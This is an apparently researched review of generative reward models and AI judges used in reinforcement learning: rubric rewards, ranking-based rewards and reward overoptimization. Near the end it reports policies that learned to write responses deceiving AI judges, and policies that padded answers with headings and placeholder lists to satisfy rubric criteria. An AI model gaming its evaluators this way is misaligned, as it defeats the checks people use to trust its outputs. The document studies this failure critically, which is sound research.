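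During training, Heimdall's accuracy in judging solutions to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its reasoning grew longer. Accuracy improved fastest early on, while the length was still fluctuating, and leveled off later as the length kept growing. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from better checking, even if longer reasoning helped near the end, although Shi and Jin present the result as accuracy scaling with length. The final score is also somewhat flattering, because the researchers used the same exam to choose which version of the model to keep.

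Adding parallel compute, with 64 sampled checks per solution and a majority vote, raised accuracy further, from 94.5% to 97.5%, which removed more than half of the remaining errors. The 94.5% baseline used random samples, not greedy decoding. On the 2025 exam, accuracy leveled off at about 96.0%. The remaining errors were consistent across samples, so more votes can't correct them.

Shi and Jin also used Heimdall to choose among many solutions to a problem. They group the solutions by final answer and give each answer a the score

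score = r − α × ln(NM) / (nM + 1),

where N is the total number of solutions, M is the number of checks per solution, n is the number of solutions that reached this answer, and r is the share of checks that approved it. They set α to 0.1. The subtracted term penalizes answers with little evidence behind them.

Suppose there are 16 solutions. One answer appears once and passes every check, while another appears ten times and passes 90% of its checks. With one check per solution, the rare answer scores 0.86 and the common answer scores 0.87, so the common answer wins. With 16 checks per solution, the rare answer wins, 0.97 to 0.90. As the number of checks grows, the decision depends less on how often the solver gave an answer and more on how often that answer passes its checks.

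On the 2025 exam, the solver got 54.2% of problems right with one attempt, and majority voting leveled off at 70%. With 256 solutions and 64 checks of each, or 16,640 outputs per problem, Heimdall raised this to 83.3%, four more problems out of 30 than majority voting. The researchers found that the best way to use limited compute is to add solutions more often than checks, because a verifier can't select a right answer that the solver never produced.

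### Breadth and depth

A longer judgment can cover more criteria (breadth) or examine fewer criteria more carefully (depth). In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether breadth and depth have the same effect. They compare breadth to parallel thinking, because each criterion is a separate look at the answers, and depth to sequential thinking.

They began with ordinary written evaluations and had a language model split each one into units. A unit contains a principle, a judgment on that principle and a verdict. They then rebuilt the units in two ways:

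- For breadth, they sampled separate evaluations of the same pair, merged their units, and removed duplicates and the rarest principles.
- For depth, they had a model solve the request first. It then rewrote the judgments on up to three principles in light of that solution.

Both took about two passes of reasoning to produce. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate 9,000 evaluations in one style, and then applied GRPO to another 21,000 examples with a reward for right verdicts. A fourth copy, Mix-GRM, learned breadth from preference data and depth from data with checkable answers. For testing, they sorted the pairs from five benchmarks into preference and correctness tasks:

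| Style of evaluation | Preference, imitation only | Correctness, imitation only | Preference, after GRPO | Correctness, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that breadth suits preference tasks and depth suits correctness tasks. The results after imitation support this, since each style helped with one kind of task and hurt the other. After GRPO, however, depth matched breadth on preference tasks and beat ordinary evaluations on both kinds. Breadth was still 4.9 points below ordinary evaluations on correctness tasks.

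Length alone can't explain these differences. The breadth judge wrote more than the depth judge, averaging 824 tokens to 702, but scored 6.2 points lower on correctness.

Two of the paper's examples suggest why. In one, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one of the answers is in English. The breadth judge applies a principle about language and rejects the English answer, while the depth judge focuses on the history and prefers it. In the other, a user asks which of several chemical reactions is most likely to occur. The breadth judge rewards the wrong answer for discussing every option in detail. The depth judge works out the right reaction first and finds that only one answer names it.

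The depth judge's advantage may come mainly from solving the problem, as RM-R1 also does for reasoning tasks, rather than from writing more about each principle. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

More principles were not always better within the breadth style either. After merging four evaluations, the researchers got higher accuracy by keeping only the ten most common principles than by keeping all of them, apparently because the rare ones added more noise than information.

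Mix-GRM averaged 79.4 over the five benchmarks, compared with 76.9 for the judge trained on ordinary evaluations and 76.5 for an 8B scalar model built on a different base model. After imitation training, Mix-GRM used the intended style on 73% of test cases. GRPO raised this to 95%, although the reward depended only on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the judge learned which style worked for which cases.

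### Where more reasoning lowers accuracy

The clearest recent evidence that written reasoning can hurt a judge comes from a matched test in *Judging in Latent Space*, where an 8B judge's average accuracy fell when it wrote an evaluation before giving a single verdict. In the matched experiment on RM-R1, written reasoning helped on all three benchmarks, but that judge was four times as large, and the gains from RM-R1's training grew with model size. A small judge may make enough mistakes in its reasoning to cancel the benefit.

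RM-R1's own scores also contain losses. Besides the Qwen-2.5-Instruct versions, Chen and colleagues trained versions built on models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The differences between these versions and the Instruct versions of the same size are:

| Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −5.1 | +2.2 | −11.3 |
| 14B | +0.7 | +5.4 | −0.7 |
| 32B | −0.5 | +4.8 | −3.2 |

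At every size, the versions built on reasoning models did better than those built on Instruct models on RM-Bench, which the researchers call the most reasoning-intensive of the three benchmarks, and worse on RMB, which tests helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the Instruct versions were trained to imitate judgments by o3 and Claude before reinforcement learning, so some of the others' loss on RMB may come from lacking that training rather than from reasoning too long.

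## 2025 to 2026: Model-written criteria used as training rewards

Most results so far come from judges scoring fixed test sets, not from training a policy on their scores. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues describe a notable gap between judges' benchmark results and their usefulness in reinforcement learning. Some researchers have tried to close this gap by preparing the criteria in advance, and others by replacing scores with rankings.

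### Writing the criteria once

Liu and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-GRM to write new criteria and weights for every judgment. They suggested preparing the criteria ahead of time to reduce computation. A model can write the criteria once for each prompt, and the developer can store them as a rubric for a judge to apply to every response.

How much compute this saves depends on how often the rubric is reused. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per prompt and made up to five passes over their data, so one rubric could serve 40 judgments. But some of their rubrics have more than 30 criteria. A judge that checked each criterion separately would make more than 1,200 checks per prompt over five passes, which could take more compute than writing new criteria each time.

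A stored rubric also applies the same criteria to every response. A judge that wrote new criteria for each response might reward one for being brief and penalize the next for lacking detail. GRPO would then treat the difference in criteria as a difference in quality.

People can also check a rubric before training starts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a chemistry question about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". One criterion requires the response to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility, and it has a weight of 4, where the most important criteria get 5. A policy trained on this rubric would probably get more reward for going along with the mistake than for pointing it out.

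However, a stored rubric can't be adapted to what the answers contain. A judge that reads an apology promising an unauthorized discount can add a criterion about unauthorized promises, while the writer of a stored rubric would have had to predict the problem. One remedy is to revise the rubric during training. In *AMARIS* (2026), a model inspects the policy's responses and recommends changes, such as a penalty for exceeding three paragraphs when the user didn't ask for a long answer. Each revision takes compute and makes scores from before and after the change harder to compare.

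### The reward is a weighted share of the criteria met

For a rubric with k criteria, Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows four of the rubric's seven criteria, with the weights the researchers gave to each level of importance, and two invented responses.

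| Criterion | Importance | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Met | Not met |

Response A calculates the full 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, which is dangerous. It still receives a reward of (1.0 + 0.3) / 3.0 = 0.43 for its arithmetic and its description of the patient. Response B gets the dose right without showing the formula, and its reward is (1.0 + 0.7) / 3.0 = 0.57. If the other responses in the group scored lower than 0.43, GRPO would make Response A more likely.

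With a single criterion, such as whether the final answer matches a reference, the formula becomes the rule-based reward that developers use for mathematics. Other researchers allow partial credit. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions by searching for sources, the judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 for a similar task, and the rubric score makes up half of the total reward. The rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool.

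### Rubrics compared with a single rating

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

In the baselines, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, either with or without the reference answer. With a rubric, the judge either checked each criterion and the formula combined the results, or it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Rating against the whole rubric worked better overall, so the best published results don't come from the formula.

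That version beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. One generic rubric for every prompt worked less well because it missed the specific requirements of each question.

A smaller experiment helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

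| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating alone | 23.9 |
| Rating with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer without any rubric added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed ratings made with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

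Small differences in this table mean little, because what appears to be the same setup as the fourth row scored 37.2 in another of the paper's experiments, 1.3 points higher. The table therefore can't establish whether models write better rubrics than people. Removing the importance labels in that experiment raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, which doesn't support giving some criteria more weight than others, at least when a model sets the weights.

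Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.250 and 0.279, compared with 0.220 to 0.254 for those trained on plain ratings. The smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, benefited most.

The main weakness of the HealthBench results is that gpt-4o-mini provided the training rewards and also graded the final policies. The physicians' criteria were independent of the model-written rubrics, but a policy could still have learned what gpt-4o-mini tends to accept. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because the questions have known answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

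### How RubricHub makes criteria harder to meet

Once a policy meets every criterion in a rubric, all its responses get a reward of 1 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues designed RubricHub, a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, to postpone that point. They produced each rubric in three stages:

1. A model drafted criteria while looking at a sample response, so that they would fit real answers. It followed general rules, such as testing only one quality per criterion.
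2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced drafts in this way. A model then merged them, removing repetition and resolving conflicts.
3. A model studied two of the highest-scoring responses and added criteria for what made them exceptional. A check that code is correct might become a check that it also handles unusual inputs efficiently.

The prompts cover medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat. Even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those the researchers trained, met only about 60% of the criteria by weight.

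The researchers started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without assistant training. They first fine-tuned it on 30,000 responses from GPT-5.1, chosen by sampling six per prompt and keeping the one with the highest rubric score. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a separate version for each of the five areas and gpt-oss-120B as the judge. The HealthBench scores were:

| Model | HealthBench |
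|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 22.8 |
| After fine-tuning only | 44.4 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 66.2 |
| After both | 69.3 |
| Qwen's own assistant version, without extended reasoning | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 |

Part of the rise from 22.8 to 69.3 comes from turning a base model into an assistant. Compared with Qwen's own assistant, the gain is 22.6 points.

The three-stage process accounts for a small part of the result. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics alone in one step, reinforcement learning reached 60.9, compared with 66.2 for the full process. Better rubrics produced a larger gain in another test, where Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but rewrote the rubrics. The HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of that gain may come from using newer and stronger models to write the rubrics.

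### Whether the training judge resembled the grader

In at least one experiment, Li and colleagues followed HealthBench's official grading procedure, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as using GPT-4 judges. If the score of 69.3 comes from the same procedure, OpenAI made both the judge used to train the policy and the one used to grade it. OpenAI also made GPT-5.1, which helped write the criteria and supplied the fine-tuning responses.

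Using judges from the same company doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Li and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the judge, reinforcement learning reached 66.4 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 with gpt-oss-120B as the judge. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-30B, it reached 62.3, although that judge agreed with people about individual criteria nearly as often as the larger ones did.

The similarity between the reward and the test is harder to dismiss. Both give points for items on a checklist, so a policy that learns to cover many items should do well on HealthBench even if its medical knowledge stays the same. Comparing the trained models with Qwen's own 14B assistant on different kinds of test gives some idea of the effect:

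| Test | How it is graded | Qwen's assistant | Trained on RubricHub | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Checklist | 46.7 | 69.3 | 22.6 |
| ResearchQA | Checklist | 65.9 | 86.2 | 20.3 |
| IFBench | Programs that check instructions | 28.2 | 51.4 | 23.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Known answers | 51.1 | 58.5 | 7.4 |

The smallest gain is on the test with known answers. The IFBench results show that large gains don't require a checklist, but the researchers took their instruction-following prompts from IFTRAIN, a dataset by the makers of IFBench. Some of the training prompts also came from ResearchQA. The medical version scored 2.1 points above GPT-5 on HealthBench, but the science version scored 27 points below GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond. The HealthBench score therefore probably reflects both better medical answers and some skill at writing what checklists reward.

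### What laboratories have documented

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the clearest early account of a laboratory using its own model as a judge. During training, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on its answers to open-ended questions. A single judgment by the model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, and a majority vote over six judgments scored 89.6. Reasoning improved most, from 84.3 to 89.2, while ordinary chat stayed at 96.9. If the single judgments were random samples, greedy decoding alone might have produced part of this gain, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM.

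This report came out four months before DeepSeek-GRM, so it can't show that DeepSeek used that model or its training method in later products. That is only a guess, though a reasonable one, since the same company developed both. The score of 89.6 measures how well DeepSeek-V3 judges, not how much its feedback improved the final model.

The evidence about rubrics at the Chinese company Moonshot AI is less direct. Li and colleagues cite the technical reports on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and on DeepSeek-V3.2 as support for breaking quality into explicit criteria. The citation links both companies to rubric-based evaluation, but it doesn't show who wrote their criteria, which model applied them, or how much the scores counted in training.

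The GLM-5 and Hunyuan-A13B reports describe training with reward models that write text. Several companies therefore use generative reward models, but these reports don't show what effect the models had, because each company changed many other parts of its training at the same time.

### Turning rankings into rewards

A rubric doesn't prevent ties. A judge that scores responses one at a time often gives several responses from the same policy the same or nearly the same reward, as *RankBuffer* (2026) shows for several training methods. If four responses score 8, 8, 8 and 7, GRPO turns those scores into advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, so it reinforces the first three equally even if one is clearly the best.

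A pairwise judge could avoid ties by using the probability of its verdict as the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this works poorly because written reasoning often pushes the probability toward 0 or 1. In a preliminary experiment, their generative model picked the better of two responses much more accurately than a scalar model, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used its probabilities to train a policy.

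Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses only the verdicts. The judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with one another, and each response earns

r = α × (number of other responses it beats),

where α is a scaling factor. GRPO cancels α when it divides by the standard deviation. If the judge ranks four responses consistently, they have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which GRPO turns into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

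Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair and prefers response A to B by 7 to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response then wins one comparison. RRC resolves such cycles by accepting the most lopsided results first and dropping any that contradict them. Here it drops the preference for C over A, leaving the order A, B, C.

Wang and colleagues argue that counting wins also measures how much better one response is than another, but this is doubtful for a small group with a consistent ranking. Four nearly identical responses would get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, just as four very different ones would, so the method could turn trivial differences into strong training signals.

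A second version of RRC compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses written by a reference model. Two similar responses can then tie by beating the same anchors, while a much better response may beat several more. The researchers present anchors as a way to save compute, but this depends on how many they use. With eight responses, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each response with eight anchors takes 64.

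They tested both versions on a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasoned before answering. The scalar and generative reward models also had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same preference data, but only the generative one learned from the written explanations. The first two tests below measure open-ended chat, the third measures mathematics and the fourth general knowledge.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
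|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | 55.4 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 52.7 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Wins against other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 55.1 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 56.9 |

Two changes raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8 to 41.3. Switching the reward from probabilities to wins against anchors added 3.6 points, and having the judge vote eight times on each comparison added 1.9. Extra judgments can therefore improve the trained policy as well as the judge's accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, ranking mainly avoided the loss that the other rewards caused.

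An outside test in *RankBuffer* confirmed only one of the two versions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts with rubrics, sampling eight responses each time. They also tested a cheaper ranking method of their own, which stores earlier responses to each prompt in order of quality. The judge finds where each new response belongs in that order, and then ranks only the responses that land in the same place. The averages over four benchmarks of chat and writing were:

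| Reward | Average score | Tokens used by the judge, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| One rubric score per response | 53.1 | 25 |
| RRC, wins against other responses | 57.7 | 201 |
| RRC, wins against anchors | 51.6 | 201 |
| Ranking against stored responses | 57.3 | 89 |

Counting wins within the group beat individual scores by 4.7 points but used eight times as many tokens. Using anchors gave a lower score than using no ranking. The researchers had to use seven existing responses as substitute anchors because Wang and colleagues had not specified a public reference model. As the policy improved, its responses may have beaten nearly all seven, which would have brought back the ties. The token count for this version is also suspect, since it exactly matches the count for the other RRC version even though this one called the judge twice as often.

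Qwen3-30B-A3B judged the responses in training and also graded all four benchmarks. Counting wins raised scores by 10.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the grader compares two responses as the judge did in training, and by 2.3 to 3.3 points on the other three. Part of the advantage of ranking may therefore come from training the policy to win the kind of comparison used in AlpacaEval 2, with the same model as judge.

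## October 2026: More accurate judges did not always train better models

A judge can do well on a benchmark and still train a poor policy, partly because the policy learns to write answers unlike any in the benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. The judges that reasoned were more accurate, but the policies they trained were usually rated lower.

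### How researchers first measured overoptimization

Measuring reward overoptimization requires a standard of quality other than the reward model itself, and human ratings are expensive at the scale needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

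The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-N score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for selections from 60,000.

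Random noise in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score would then rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall. The reward model's errors must have had some other pattern that the policy could exploit.

Larger reward models reached higher gold scores before the decline. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

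### Accuracy was already a weak predictor

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. The researchers made ten reward models from the same base model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and treated each one in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship) between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could train policies of quite different quality.

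Frick and colleagues ran a similar test with human voters. Nine reward models each picked better and worse responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. Accuracy on PPE Preference, a set of votes from the same site, best predicted the outcome. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

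A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can train a worse policy. InternLM2's 20B reward model averaged 63% on PPE Correctness and its 7B model averaged 60%, but the policy trained with the 20B model earned an Arena rating of 1173, compared with 1204 for the policy trained with the 7B model. The original Llama model was rated 1178.

The problem also affects generative judges. *R-Align* (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three benchmarks. It reports that a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with the first judge but collapsed when trained with the second, although its reward rose steadily in both cases.

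### An experiment with short stories

Raychev and colleagues chose creative writing because no program can check whether a story is good. The experiment had three stages:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This model, the Gold evaluator, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.
2. The Gold evaluator labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The researchers used these labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.
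3. The judges trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, and the Gold evaluator compared the results.

They trained two kinds of judge at each size. An Answer-Only judge reads two stories and outputs only "A" or "B". It learned by imitating the Gold evaluator's verdicts. A Thinking judge writes its reasoning first. It learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts.

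The Thinking judges could also earn a bonus for being right with the stories in both orders. The bonus had no effect because it doubled the reward of every correct judgment in a group, and GRPO cancels that kind of scaling.

The policies learned through online DPO. Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of preference pairs, while the online version has the current policy write two new stories for each prompt and asks the judge which is better. The judge reads the stories in both orders, and the system discards the pair if the two verdicts contradict each other. For each remaining pair, training minimizes

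loss = −ln σ(β × [g(preferred story) − g(rejected story)]),

where g is the logarithm of the policy's probability for the story divided by a fixed reference model's probability for it. If g is 10 for the preferred story and −15 for the other, then with the usual β of 0.02 the loss is −ln σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Widening the gap lowers the loss.

### Answer-Only judges usually trained the higher-rated policy

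Training improved the judges considerably, raising the 4B Thinking judge's agreement with the Gold evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%. Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges at every size.

The ranking usually reversed when the judges trained policies. The researchers saved stories from each policy every ten training steps and gave each snapshot an Elo rating based on the Gold evaluator's comparisons. On this scale, a lead of D points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The table compares the highest rating each policy reached:

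| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only peak minus Thinking peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak in seven of eight settings. The average gap of 126 points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals for these gaps are entirely above zero, but all eight cover only the uncertainty from the particular comparisons the researchers recorded. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, so it is unknown how much the gaps would vary between runs.

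Policies trained by Thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. The 4B policy trained by a 4B Thinking judge was clearly overoptimized. Between steps 320 and 460, its own judge's rating of it rose from 1808 to 1971, while the Gold evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, a policy trained by an off-the-shelf Thinking judge had a higher Gold rating, 542, although it had rated lower ten steps earlier.

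In a separate experiment, a 4B Thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better. This compares only two versions of one judge, so it is weak evidence for stopping a judge's training early, though it does suggest trying several versions.

### Larger judges helped even small policies

Replacing a 4B Answer-Only judge with a 14B one raised the peak rating of a 4B policy from 1488 to 1719, so a larger judge can help even when the current one is already as big as the policy. The effect of judge size was less consistent for Thinking judges. The policy trained with the 8B judge peaked at 1507, while the one trained with the 14B judge peaked at 1451.

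The researchers fitted a formula to all 16 runs to summarize the effect of size. Doubling an Answer-Only judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points in the average of a policy's five best ratings, while doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176. For Thinking judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The formula has six adjustable numbers for only 16 runs, so its close fit doesn't mean it would predict new runs.

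Larger policies peaked sooner under a 4B Thinking judge. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they measured progress by KL divergence instead of training steps.

In this experiment, with an Answer-Only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 let the policy move further from the reference model and raised its peak from about 378 to 1122. The sweep stopped at step 260, so a later decline remains possible.

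### Why accuracy can be a poor guide

Static accuracy gives every error the same weight, whatever its effect on the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes the general argument that reward errors vary in how they affect training, so researchers should not treat them all as equally harmful.

For DPO, the difference follows from the loss. Let Δ be the gap g(better story) − g(worse story). If the judge picks the wrong story, the gradient of the loss changes by

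β × ∇Δ,

where ∇Δ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to widen the gap. Every error therefore pushes the policy in a direction that depends on the particular pair of stories.

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs of human-written stories. The first judge's mistakes are scattered, so they push the policy in many directions and partly cancel. The second judge's mistakes all favor stories that end with a moral, so they push the policy in the same direction, and soon most of its stories end with a moral. The second judge will do more damage even though both are equally accurate on the human-written pairs.

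Raychev and colleagues did not record enough data to check whether this explains their results. They also hypothesize that, because GRPO rewarded only the verdict, it may have taught the Thinking judges reasoning that reaches the right verdict on Reddit stories but is unreliable on stories written by a policy.

### The comparison depends on the Gold evaluator

The Thinking judges differed from the Answer-Only judges in both output and training method, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself made the judges worse at training policies. A fairer test would also include policies trained by a Thinking judge that had learned through imitation.

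The Gold evaluator may also bias the results. It is an Answer-Only model from the same Qwen3 family as every judge in the study. On stories unlike those from Reddit, it and the Answer-Only judges may default to the same preferences. Policies trained by Answer-Only judges would then score well because their judges resemble the evaluator.

A small check with a different judge does little to remove this doubt. The researchers had Qwen3-235B compare the best-rated outputs of the two kinds of policy on 80 prompts. It preferred the Answer-Only side 42 times, while the Elo gaps in the table would predict about 60. The count was 17 out of 40 for policies trained with 4B judges and 25 out of 40 for those trained with 14B judges. Most of the advantage disappeared when the grader changed, though the second judge also used different instructions and read each pair in only one order.

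No person graded the models' stories. The only human judgments in the study were Reddit votes on stories written by people, and the Gold evaluator disagreed with about a fifth of those votes. High ratings also coincided with repetitive writing. When the 4B policy trained with a 4B Answer-Only judge reached its peak rating, 94% of its stories shared the same opening line. Readers who saw several would probably notice, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't penalize an opening that both use.

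The study also provides little evidence on whether extra votes help during training. A majority vote over 5 or 16 judgments modestly improved the Thinking judges' static accuracy, but to save computation, the researchers used one judgment per order when training policies.

### A reasoning reference judge reversed the result

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, reached the opposite conclusion about which judges train better policies. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 judges on gpt-oss-120b's scores for general requests. Some of these judges output only a score from 0 to 9, while others reasoned first.

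Policies trained by judges without reasoning showed the familiar pattern of rising scores from the training judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Policies trained by reasoning judges reached very high gold scores, and did better when the judge reasoned for longer. The two kinds of judge had been much closer in static accuracy, so accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well a judge would train a policy.

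The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers found this step essential, and training with GRPO alone did not produce the same benefit. The Thinking judges in the story experiment had no reasoning to imitate, because the Gold evaluator wrote none. In both studies, the judges that trained better models were those whose training and output most resembled the gold judge's. This resemblance may matter more than whether a judge reasons.

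The high gold scores were also misleading. The policies had learned to write responses that deceive AI judges instead of fulfilling the request, and these fooled the gold judge even though its prompt included instructions against them. An 8B Llama policy trained this way won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A higher rating from a stronger AI judge is therefore not enough to show that a policy has improved, including in the story experiment.

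Static accuracy can be more useful where an objective measure of success exists. *RoboReward* (2026) trained vision-language models to predict rewards from videos of simulated robot tasks, then used them for reinforcement learning. More accurate reward models led to better robot performance, and the correlation was strong. The simulator supplied both the correct rewards and the final measure of success, so a policy couldn't improve its measured result by getting a high score from another judge.

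### Rubric Dropout makes shortcuts less reliable

Written rubrics don't prevent overoptimization. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked policies as they trained on the medical and science parts of RubricHub. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, presented the work in September 2026. The training judge was gpt-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded the policy's answers to new questions using different rubrics.

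On difficult medical questions from HealthBench, the stronger judge's score for an 8B policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions from ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell by almost 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

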